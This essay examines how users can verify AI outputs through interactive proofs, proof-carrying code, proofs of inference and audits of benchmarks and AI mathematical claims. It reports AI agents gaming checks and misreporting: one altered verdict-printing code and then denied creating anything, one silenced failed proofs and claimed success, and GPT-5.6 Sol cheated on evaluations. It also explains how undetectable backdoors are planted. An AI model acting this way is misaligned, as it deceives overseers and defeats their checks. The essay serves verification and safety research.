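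For an interactive proof, hosting V on the developer's server would be a mistake even if V's code were intact and the developer reported its verdicts faithfully. In the proof that two graphs differ, a cheating prover fails because it cannot see V's coin flips. A prover that can read the memory of V's machine can see every flip and use it to give the right reply in each round. V would then always accept a false claim, however many rounds it ran.

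The last step, reporting the verdict, also needs protection. Philipp tested his system with deliberately altered code, including a checker with two exit commands swapped so that it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof. It still passed formal verification, because the proof of soundness covered the check but not the printing. Philipp then extended the proof to the choice of verdict, but the code that displays it must still be trusted. In another test, he instructed an AI agent to deceive the system's checks. The agent changed the code that prints the verdict, then stated in its final report that it had created nothing. For reasons like these, an agent's report on its own work doesn't count as evidence in Philipp's system, and a separate agent repeats every check from a clean start.

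Even this separation is incomplete, because the tools that keep the agents from changing the specifications run under the agents' own user account. Philipp acknowledges that an agent that tried to disable these tools might succeed.

The problem is smaller if the developer writes V but the user runs it. If the code is public and short, other people can read it. If the proof format is public, they can also write a second checker, and a false proof would then have to pass both. Philipp's system has two checkers for most of its formats. Separate agents wrote them, but the second group had read the first group's specifications and proofs, so both checkers could contain the same mistake.

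A user often has enough computing power to run V herself. *iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) presents a model checker, a program that determines whether every possible behaviour of a system, such as a circuit, meets a given requirement. It is designed for a client with a weak computer who uses a powerful but untrusted server. The server solves the problem and sends the client a record of the operations it performed. To check the record without repeating the operations, the client turns the logical formulas in it into polynomials, as in the proof of IP = PSPACE, and asks the server for their values at random points.

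In experiments that allowed the server's side up to 15 minutes, the client's side never took more than 3.6 seconds, and the soundness error was never above about 1 in 4 million. The server took on average 5.84 times as long to solve a problem as NuSMV, an established model checker.

### A developer who plants a backdoor

The four premises are supposed to protect the user against any developer, including one who has sabotaged the model in a way that no test can reveal. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that such sabotage is possible under standard cryptographic assumptions. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the model on applications it kept aside, and the model does well. But the company has built in a backdoor that lets it get any application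 approved by changing a few insignificant digits of the requested amount, and it could sell this service to applicants.

The backdoor relies on a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a matching public key. In outline, the company adds a routine that reads part of each application as a signature and changes the model's output if the signature is valid. On all other applications, the altered model behaves exactly like the original. To find even one input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. Even a tester who has seen some backdoored applications can't make a new one.

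This construction works for any model, but it hides the backdoor only from people who can do no more than query the model. Someone who read the model's code might notice the extra routine. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give another construction for two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can then distinguish the model from an honestly trained one, even if the bank has all the weights and the training data. The researchers did not prove this for large language models.

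They also considered ways to disable a backdoor without finding it, all of which have limits. The bank could train the model a little further, but the company can build the signature backdoor to survive this. The bank could add random noise to each application, but it would have to know roughly how large the company's changes are. It could demand a proof that the company carried out the training correctly, including the choice of random numbers. Such proofs take much more work than the training, and they don't cover the case in which the bank is also paying for the company's expertise.

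A sound verifier can reject a backdoored model's wrong answers without finding or disabling the backdoor. Suppose a developer plants one in a model for greatest common divisors, so that the model gives a wrong answer whenever the digits of the two numbers contain a valid signature. If 1071 and 462 were such a pair, the model might answer 7 instead of 21. V would reject this, whatever coefficients the model sent. The secret key lets the developer control what the model writes, but nothing it could write would prove a false claim. V's soundness holds even against provers with unlimited computing power, whereas the backdoor stays hidden only from testers with limited computing power.

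The bank itself gains nothing from this. It has no V to run, because there is no exact ground truth for whether an applicant deserves a loan.

A backdoor can do damage even where V exists. It could make the model write bad proofs, or none, on inputs the developer chooses, so that particular users get only rejections. Measuring the model's verifiability beforehand would give no warning, because a tester has practically no chance of trying such an input. If a question has several correct answers, the backdoor could also make the model give the one that suits the developer, and a correct answer can still do harm.

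### Proof-carrying code

Operating system designers faced a similar problem long before language models existed. An operating system's kernel (unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel) is the central program that controls the machine. Some applications run faster if the kernel executes part of their code, but unsafe code can overwrite the kernel's memory. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that whoever supplies the code should also supply a proof that it is safe. They called this proof-carrying code.

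1. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy. It states which parts of memory a program may read and write, and it includes a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
2. The code's producer applies the procedure to the program, proves the resulting formula and attaches the proof to the code.
3. The kernel applies the procedure to the code it has received, and then checks that the attached proof proves exactly this formula.

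Because the kernel works out the formula itself, the producer can't substitute an easier one. If somebody changes the code in transit, the formula will usually change too, and the old proof will no longer prove it. If the proof is still valid, the altered code is also safe.

This arrangement satisfies three of the four premises by design. The host chooses the specification, runs the check and refuses to execute code that fails. Necula and Lee's implementation of the check was about five pages of C code, and they suggested that programmers who didn't trust it could easily write their own.

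The researchers tested the method on four packet filters, small programs that examine each incoming piece of network data and decide whether to pass it to an application. The filters had between 8 and 47 instructions, and checking a proof took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds. The kernel checked each proof once and could then run the filter without further safety checks. The filters ran about ten times as fast as those of the standard system, the BSD Packet Filter, which checked each operation as it ran. For one filter, the time saved made up for the proof check after 1,200 packets, a little over a second of the traffic that the researchers had recorded on a university network.

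Necula and Lee also compared proofs with digital signatures, which software companies use to vouch for their programs. A signature shows where a program comes from, but a company can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one. A developer can likewise vouch for an unsafe AI model.

### Why proof-carrying code stayed rare

The hard part was producing the proofs. No algorithm can prove every true formula of the kind that safety policies generate. Necula and Lee's packet filters were easy cases because they had no loops. For a program with a loop, the prover needs an invariant, a statement that remains true each time the loop repeats, and the researchers had to write these invariants by hand. They also warned that proofs could in principle grow exponentially with program length, although this did not happen in their examples.

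Eight years later, the invited talk *What's the future for proof-carrying code?* (2004) still described the field as "very far" from delivering its promised benefits. It said the two hardest questions were which policies to enforce and how the producer is to generate the proof. *Open Problems with Certifying Compilation* notes that the method moves the hard work from the code's user to its producer but does not eliminate it.

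Linux lets users load small programs in a format called eBPF, but instead of asking for proofs, the kernel analyses each program itself. This spares users from having to prove anything, but it adds a complicated analysis to what must be trusted. Nelson, Wang and Torlak (2021) point out in *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers* that bugs in the analysis can let malicious programs through.

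Interest in proofs has revived. *bpf* (Sun, 2025), a proposed change to Linux, keeps the kernel's own analysis but adds a proof when that analysis is not enough. Solvers with more than 500,000 lines of code search for the proof outside the kernel, and about 5,000 lines inside the kernel check it. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) would leave the whole search to untrusted software. Fink's prototype handles a subset of eBPF programs, and he regards the safety policy as a central design problem because it has to cover everything a program may do and keep up with changes to Linux.

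AI models may make proofs much easier to produce. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026) reports that Claude Code, a programming agent, developed a machine-checked proof that one stage of a compiler is correct, with high-level guidance from researchers and only occasional help with the reasoning. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes applying the scheme to the actions of AI agents. The user fixes a policy, and the agent has to supply a certificate that its proposed action complies. Neither development settles which policy to enforce.

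### Acting on rejected or unchecked answers

A kernel won't run a program that fails its check, but a person may well use an answer that V has rejected. In the GCD experiment by Amit and colleagues, V rejected 39.7% of the answers from the model trained by plain Transcript Learning, and about 97% of those rejected answers were right. A student who used this model would soon notice the pattern and might stop paying attention to V.

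This would do little harm as long as the model was honest. But a dishonest developer could have the model give a wrong answer with an invalid proof, and the student couldn't tell it from any other rejected answer. The four premises protect her only if she disregards rejected answers even when she knows that most of them are right. The experiment involved no users, so it doesn't show how many people would do that.

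Programmers who write for Linux can't overrule the kernel when it rejects a program, and have to rewrite their code by trial and error until it passes. Sun reports that his method gets 403 of 512 previously rejected programs accepted, so the kernel had been rejecting many safe programs. The 512 programs come from a collection that illustrates such false alarms, so the figure doesn't show how common they are. Software for using AI models could work the same way, displaying an answer only after V had accepted it. Nobody could then act on a rejected answer.

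Checking only some of the answers is not enough. Suppose a user checks one answer in ten, chosen at random, and acts on the other nine without checking them. The probability that she acts on a given wrong answer is then at least 90%, however good V is, and can be as high as 0.9 + 0.1s. Spot checks may reveal that a model is often wrong, but a developer who needs her to act on only one wrong answer will probably succeed.

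People can also act on an unchecked answer without knowing it. Philipp cites an industrial report about a coding agent that could not complete some of its proofs. The agent added an assumption that silenced the failed checks, then reported success. A user who relied on the agent's summary would have violated premise 4 while believing that a verifier had accepted the code.

### What still depends on the developer

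Soundness prevents the developer from passing off wrong answers as right ones, but it does not require the developer to provide any answers. The developer can still withdraw the model, limit access to it or raise the price. Producing proofs also takes computing time, as shown by the slower server in the work of Czerner and colleagues, and the user may have to pay for attempts that V rejects.

The rate of rejections also depends on the developer. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* notes that a third party can update a model's weights separately from the software that uses them. An update might double the number of rejections overnight, though it could not make V accept more wrong answers than s allows. The user can track the rate on her own questions, since V does not need an answer key. She can also take her questions to another company and keep the same V, which accepts a correct proof from any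 model, but that helps only if another model can prove the answers she needs.

Checking an answer also doesn't keep the question private. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can read whatever the user asks, and V can't control what happens to it. Zero-knowledge proofs reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim, and *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* includes them as an option. But they hide the prover's information from the verifier, so here they would protect the developer's secrets, while the user would still have to send the developer her question.

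## What a benchmark score says and what an accepted proof says

A user who is deciding whether to rely on a model may hear four different claims about it, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The model is right on average | Its results on a random sample of questions, marked by a reliable checker |
| This answer is right | A proof that a sound verifier accepts |
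| This output came from that model | A proof that the developer ran that model on that question |
| The model really obtained its published score | A proof of the same kind for every test question, and of the marking |

Evidence for one claim may give no support to another. A developer may honestly report a score from a test with a faulty answer key. An output may come from the advertised model and still be wrong. V may accept a model's proof that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 even if the model gets most other pairs wrong.

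### How often accepted answers are wrong

Soundness alone does not limit the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which also depends on how often the model is right. Let p be the share of right answers, and suppose that the model can prove all of them. If V accepts wrong answers as often as its soundness error s allows, the wrong share of accepted answers is

(1 − p)s / (p + (1 − p)s).

Suppose s is 1%, which is poor for a verifier, and a model gives 10,000 answers. If the model is right 90% of the time, 9,000 answers are right and 1,000 are wrong. V accepts about 10 of the wrong ones, so about 0.11% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model is right only 1% of the time, 100 answers are right and 9,900 are wrong. V accepts about 99 of the wrong ones, so nearly half of the accepted answers are wrong even though V hasn't changed, just as many positive results from a test for a rare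 disease can be false.

The model's skill at proving also matters, though less. If the more accurate model could prove only 60% of its right answers, V would accept 5,400 right answers and still about 10 wrong ones, so about 0.18% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

When s = 0, the numerator is zero for any p. The verifier for greatest common divisors has s = 0, so any answer it accepts is certain to be correct, even if the model is right only once in a million attempts. When s is larger, the user's confidence in an accepted answer still depends partly on the model's accuracy, which she hoped not to have to take on trust.

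### Retries and repeated checks

Suppose the user's software lets the model try again whenever V rejects. If s is 1% and V uses fresh randomness each time, V rejects a wrong answer 100 times in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so it accepts the answer at some point with probability up to 63%. If the model that is right 90% of the time submits each wrong answer up to 100 times, the wrong share of accepted answers can rise from 0.11% to 6.6%.

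V must flip new coins for each attempt. In the proof that two graphs differ, V rejects at the first wrong reply, which reveals that round's coin flip to the prover. If V reused the same 24 coin flips on every attempt, a cheating prover could correct one reply after each rejection and get a false claim accepted after at most 24 failures.

V can offset retries by running the whole check r times within each attempt, with fresh coins each time, and accepting only if every run succeeds. This multiplies the work by r and lowers the soundness error from s to sʳ, so three runs reduce an error of 1% to one in a million. A wrong answer that gets 100 attempts then has about a 0.01% chance of being accepted. Even for the model that is right 1% of the time, only about 0.01% of answers accepted at the first attempt are wrong.

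Repetition makes even a very weak check reliable. Gozon and Tian describe a protocol in which the prover claims it can colour the points of a graph with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The prover commits to a colour for every point, as if locking each in a box. V then picks a random line and opens the boxes for the two points it joins, to check that their colours differ. If the graph has 100 lines and the claim is false, V may miss the fault 99% of the time. After 1,000 independent rounds, the prover's chance of passing every one is at most about 0.004%.

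Repeating the protocol lowers the soundness error, but a trained model, unlike an honest prover, may fail some of the repetitions. If a model handles each round correctly 98% of the time, it gets through 24 rounds only 62% of the time, so the verifier can end up rejecting many of its right answers.

The runs also have to be independent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* lists independent rounds as an assumption of its authors' earlier guarantees for people who question a language model, but someone who misunderstands a point once will probably misunderstand it again. Repetition also doesn't help against a bug in V's code, because a false proof that exploits the bug may pass every time.

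### Benchmarks with faulty checkers

A benchmark score also depends on a checker, usually an answer key or a set of tests, and nobody has proved these checkers sound or complete. An incomplete checker rejects some right answers, which lowers the score, while an unsound one accepts some wrong answers, which raises it. Audits of coding benchmarks in 2026 found both kinds of error.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI selected the tasks in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three experts had reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a new audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each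 task and found material flaws in 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a working solution with a different function name failed. Another 18.8% had a different completeness failure, in which the tests checked for features that the description left out.

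The auditors chose tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the faulty tasks they found number 82, or 16.4% of the 500. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tasks could account for most of the remaining failures.

OpenAI also found that some of the tasks had been in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and in its reasoning the model recalled from the project's release notes roughly when that parameter was introduced. The tests correctly accepted a working change, so soundness did not fail. But a score on familiar tasks is a poor estimate of how the model will do on new ones.

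OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and withdrew the recommendation in July. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents supervised by humans judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. Most of the faults were again completeness failures, such as overly strict tests and prompts that omitted requirements. An independent audit, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable for similar reasons.

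Some tests in SWE-Bench Pro had the opposite fault and let incomplete solutions pass, which is a soundness failure. The agents identified this as the fault in 4.1% of tasks, and the human engineers identified it as the main fault in 9.4%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. If the copied code works, the tests are sound as a check on the code but not as evidence that the model could have written it.

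Wrong code gets through SWE-bench Verified too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 AI-written changes alongside human-written ones, without telling them which were which. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests, after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. Some rejections were for poor style, which the tests were not meant to measure. Others were soundness failures, where the code didn't solve the problem or broke something else. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models had no chance to revise their work.

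METR also had maintainers review a few changes that had failed the tests, and they found a valid change on only one of 27 tasks. This result doesn't contradict OpenAI's 59.4%, which measures something different. A test can be strict enough to fail some correct solutions even if METR's small sample included none of them.

The largest effect on a published figure comes from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR reports a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. During the tests, Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) gives three results:

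| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. A scorer is meant to test whether the model can do the task by permitted means, so it is unsound if it accepts a cheat. METR's standard method counts detected cheats as failures, but it does not correct for cheats it misses.

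The completeness failures lower scores and the soundness failures raise them, and none of these audits shows how far the two effects cancel out. So two models with the same score may differ in how many of their passing answers are correct.

### A developer's figure for verifiability

Verifiability, like a benchmark score, is an average over a distribution of questions. A developer who advertises a "96% self-proving" model is therefore making another benchmark claim about questions the developer chose.

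The user can instead measure the acceptance rate β on her own questions. If V accepts 150 of 200 answers and s is 1%, she can use the bound β − s to estimate that the model gets at least about 74% of such questions right. With a sample of 200, this estimate has an uncertainty of about six percentage points either way.

Her count of rejections also limits how many of the accepted answers are likely to be wrong. With s at 1%, V rejects on average at least 99 wrong attempts for each one that it accepts. So if V accepts 90 answers and rejects 10, she should expect at most about 0.1 wrong answers among the 90, or 0.11%. If V accepts 2 and rejects 98, she should expect up to one, which is half of what V accepted. In general, the expected number of wrong acceptances is at most

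s/(1 − s) × the expected number of rejections.

The count has to include every failed attempt. If the software retries until V accepts an answer and shows only that answer, the user has no sign that anything is wrong.

### Verifying a claim about average accuracy

A buyer who has questions with known answers can test a seller's accuracy claim herself. If a model is right 80% of the time, its score on 1,000 randomly chosen questions will be within about 2.5 percentage points of 80%, 19 times out of 20.

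It is harder to find out whether 80% accuracy is good. In the MIT lecture slides *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) describes a seller who has supposedly collected plenty of good data and offers a model with 80% accuracy. Another model of the same type might reach 95%, and the buyer can't tell without repeating the training.

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) studies a way to check this, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification. L is the lowest error rate that any model in a fixed class achieves. The verifier, who has some labelled examples, exchanges messages with the seller. If the seller is honest, the verifier should end up with a model whose error rate is at most L + ε, except with a small probability δ. If the seller is dishonest, the probability that the verifier accepts a worse model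 should be at most δ.

An example shows how a seller can prove that no model in a class is much better than the one offered. Suppose every model in the class predicts that borrowers will repay a loan if their income is at least some threshold t. The seller offers the rule with t = a, which is wrong for 10% of borrowers: 5% earn less than a but repaid, and 5% earn at least a but defaulted. Any rule with a higher threshold is still wrong about all the repayers who earn less than a. Any rule with a lower threshold is still wrong about all the defaulters who earn at least a. So every rule in the class is wrong for at least 5% of borrowers. The buyer only has to estimate the sizes of these two groups from her own records, without trying other thresholds. The argument rules out a rule that is wrong for 1% of borrowers, though not one that is wrong for 6%.

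Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for one class of functions, verifying takes far fewer labelled examples than learning. For a second class, the buyer needs only random examples, while the seller has to choose particular inputs and obtain their labels. They also found a class for which verifying takes about as many examples as learning, so the seller's help is of little use to the buyer. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) adds protocols for further classes of Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs consist of zeros and ones. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) cites an extension to more general statistical algorithms. These results concern mathematical classes that are much simpler than language models. Even a successful PAC verification doesn't show that any particular answer is right.

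### Proving which model produced an output

A developer can advertise one model and serve another, and users can rarely tell from the output. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that better models may cost more to run, so a provider has a reason to substitute a cheaper one.

Running a trained model is called inference, and a proof of inference shows which model the provider ran. It works roughly as follows.

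1. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights. This is a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find other weights that share it.
2. The model receives a question x and gives an output y.
3. The developer produces a proof that a model with the stated architecture, and with weights that match the hash, turns x into y.
4. The user checks the proof and compares its hash with the published one.

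The proof is zero-knowledge, which keeps the weights secret. Much of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a prover can write these products as sums and apply the sum-check protocol to them. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) does this for the linear parts of the model. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of the network separately, which lets many machines work in parallel.

The guarantee is weaker than that of a classical interactive proof because it protects the user only against provers with realistic computing resources. A short hash cannot be unique to one model, so a prover with unlimited computing power could find a different model with the same hash.

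More importantly, the proof doesn't show that y is right. Woodcock and colleagues distinguish checking that somebody ran a given program faithfully from checking that the program does what it should. If the backdoored model for greatest common divisors answers 7 instead of 21, its developer can still honestly prove that the 7 came from the published weights. Conversely, when the verifier for greatest common divisors accepts 21, that doesn't show which model found the answer.

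Proofs of inference are therefore most useful when no verifier exists for the answers. The bank in the backdoor example could check that a loan decision came from the model it had tested, but that model would still contain the backdoor.

### What proofs of inference cost

A proof of inference takes much longer to produce than to check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a system from 2024, on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The prover needed 388.3 seconds for one inference, and the verifier checked the 183-kilobyte proof in 2.36 seconds.

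*DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, plus 986 seconds to commit to its weights and values. At that rate, with a separate proof for each token, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days to prove, plus about 23 days for the commitments. The paper calls current methods impractical for production.

That estimate is too pessimistic for newer systems, because a language model can process a finished text in a single pass. Much of the progress has been on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *zkGPT* (2025) can prove one GPT-2 inference in under 25 seconds. *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a researcher's note on a May 2026 talk, reports lower overhead per token but still calls it a major bottleneck, at more than 1,000 times that of plain inference.

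| Source of figure | Model | Work proved | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | One token | 2,781 s |
| *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* | GPT-2 | One token | 1.5 s |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 125 million parameters | 512 tokens | 15.7 s |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion parameters | 512 tokens | 130.6 s |

The systems ran on different hardware and don't all prove the same operations, so the table shows only a rough trend. In the *zkLLMPoT* measurements, a model 104 times as large took only 8.3 times as long, which is encouraging for larger models. Still, none of these measurements includes a model with more than 13 billion parameters.

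Stronger claims come from industry. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes the August 2026 launch of Attestable, a company that announced it had made such proofs practical. The company labels its benchmarks as alpha results. They were run on a single graphics processor with texts of up to 16,000 tokens.

The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* needs less computation but is somewhat less sound. The prover commits to all the intermediate values of a run, which takes 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B. The client then requests the values and weights along a random path through the network and can check them in 12.44 milliseconds. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, and reveals a small part of the weights. Because the client sees only a sample, a prover who has changed a small part of the computation may go undetected on any one query, though repeated queries make detection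 more likely.

### Proving a benchmark score

South and colleagues use proofs of inference to show that a score is genuine. The developer runs the model on every question in a public test and proves that each output came from weights with the same hash. Anyone can then check the proofs, compare the outputs with the answer key and work out the score. If the developer wants to keep the outputs private, a further proof can show that they were marked correctly and reveal only the total, but this also hides where the mistakes are. A face-recognition model with a good overall score may do much worse on some groups of people, and outsiders could discover this only from the individual outputs.

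A proven score applies to the hashed weights, so users also need to know that the developer still serves the same model. South and colleagues suggest that the developer answer at once and prove the inference later, or only on demand. Suppose a provider uses a cheaper model for 1% of queries and auditors demand proofs for random queries. The auditors have a 63% chance of catching at least one substitution after 100 demands and a 95% chance after 300. Random audits are therefore useful against a provider who routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but they will probably miss a single substituted answer.

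The computation required is a serious obstacle here as well. Even for South and colleagues' tiny nanoGPT, proving took 2,781 seconds per token, so a test with 1,000 one-token answers would take one machine 32 days. The prover also needed a 219-gigabyte key. Newer systems would be much faster, but coding benchmarks require long outputs and then run the resulting code. If the code is to stay private, the developer would have to prove that it was run correctly too.

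For now, users who doubt a developer's scores mostly depend on outside evaluators, who may not be fully independent. METR ran its own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, but under an agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve METR's post. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

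A proof of the score would remove the need to trust whoever ran the test, but it would not improve the test. South and colleagues write that such an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". The developer can prove a score that is too low if hidden tests reject working code, or too high if they accept broken code. A developer could also train a model on the test questions, obtain a perfect score and prove it, because the model did give those answers. Or the developer could run 50 versions of a model and prove only the best result, and the proof would not reveal the other 49.

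## Mathematical claims by AI companies and what outsiders could check

Between October 2025 and November 2026, people at OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their companies' models had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Mathematics should be the subject where outsiders least need to trust a developer, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it. But how much outsiders could check varied widely, because some of these claims came with a complete formal proof and others with no proof.

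### Ten Erdős problems

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them and marks which are open. The Decoder reports that Bloom objected right away. On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. The OpenAI researchers who had spread the claim admitted their mistake.

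Weil's post contained no proofs, and the error came out quickly because the man who kept the list corrected it. A machine-checked proof would not have exposed the error, because the published solutions were presumably right and a sound verifier would have accepted formal versions of them. Checking a proof does not establish whether it is new. That requires a literature search, which GPT-5 had done well.

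### The withheld Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced three results and released the model's output for two of them. One is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns turning a thin needle in as little space as possible. The other is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which proposes a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies physicists' understanding of the universe. Whether the theory has a firm mathematical basis is part of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each problem.

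OpenAI says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory exists in the mathematical sense. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), the company kept the 1,147-page proof private and left a "shepherding committee" of five physicists to decide what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

Reading a long machine-written proof before publishing it has some merit. But until the committee releases the proof, outsiders have even less evidence to check than they had with the Erdős problems, where Bloom could compare the claim with the literature. If the five physicists decide that the proof is right, everyone else will still have to take their word for it.

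### First Proof

Sceptics can check a published proof written in ordinary language, but they need experts to do it. Eleven mathematicians compiled First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems whose answers no model could have seen in training. They kept their own solutions encrypted until 13 February 2026, which gave participants a week. According to The Sociable, the organisers also tried existing systems, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink. The systems produced proofs for all ten problems, but experts found only two of them correct.

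Confidence therefore did not indicate which proofs were right. If ten problems are any indication, another proof from the same systems would probably have been wrong.

On 14 February, OpenAI published its own attempts, made with models it had not yet released. After consulting experts, it said in one statement that at least five of its answers had a high chance of being correct, and in another that at least six did. Outside mathematicians found possible gaps in at least one of the six. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the work a week-long "side-sprint" and conceded that its methodology left a lot to be desired.

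The models also worked alongside mathematicians who knew the fields, while the rules of First Proof require all the mathematical ideas to come from the AI. A reader can look for gaps in a finished proof but can't see who thought of each step, and so has to trust OpenAI about where the ideas came from.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Another of the Millennium problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down, its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. It released a paper and a complete proof in Lean, but a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later found that the two don't match.

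Anyone can check the mathematics by running the Lean proof, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, but only organisations with similar budgets could repeat the search. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* gives a reported cost of $15 million, with 10,000 AI systems working in parallel. A sceptic can check whether the theorem is true without repeating the search.

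Running the proof can't settle who deserves credit for it. On that question, outsiders have only the statements of the people involved. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about progress that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had made on related equations. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Lean played a major role in their project too. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had followed directions from their unpublished work, which OpenAI denied. He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI later credited Buckmaster and Alpöge with concurrent work on one of the problems and offered to recognise their priority.

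### OpenAI's catalogue of manuscripts

In October, OpenAI published a catalogue of manuscripts by an unreleased model. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Press reports counted 722 manuscripts in 372 families, and by 9 October the catalogue listed 719. Many but not all of the manuscripts come with Lean versions. OpenAI warns that some of the results without a Lean version could have issues, and it lists the review status of the Lean versions as unchecked.

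If a sound kernel accepts a proof, it doesn't matter how many other attempts failed, but that number does matter for a manuscript in ordinary language. Until experts have read the manuscript, how far to trust it depends on how often the model's manuscripts are right and how OpenAI chose which ones to publish. Outsiders learn about both mainly from OpenAI.

A missing manuscript also does not show that a problem has no solution. Kang and Kim prove that any automated search with a limited number of attempts will fail on infinitely many statements that have proofs, however good the model that suggests the candidates.

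The catalogue's best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann Hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros except some well-understood ones have a real part of 1/2. OpenAI claims in one manuscript the weaker result that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and a still weaker bound of 11/12 in another.

OpenAI departed from its standard procedure for this work. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) notes that people also edited the 11/12 manuscript to make it more readable. On 22 October, more than two weeks after the date on the manuscript, the mathematician Alexander Dunn said he believed it was correct, but he and others were still reviewing it. Dunn was unusually well placed to read it because his earlier techniques had contributed to the proof.

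### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced in a four-page note on his website that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. He published the proof only in Lean, and it is too long for anyone to check by reading. It has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

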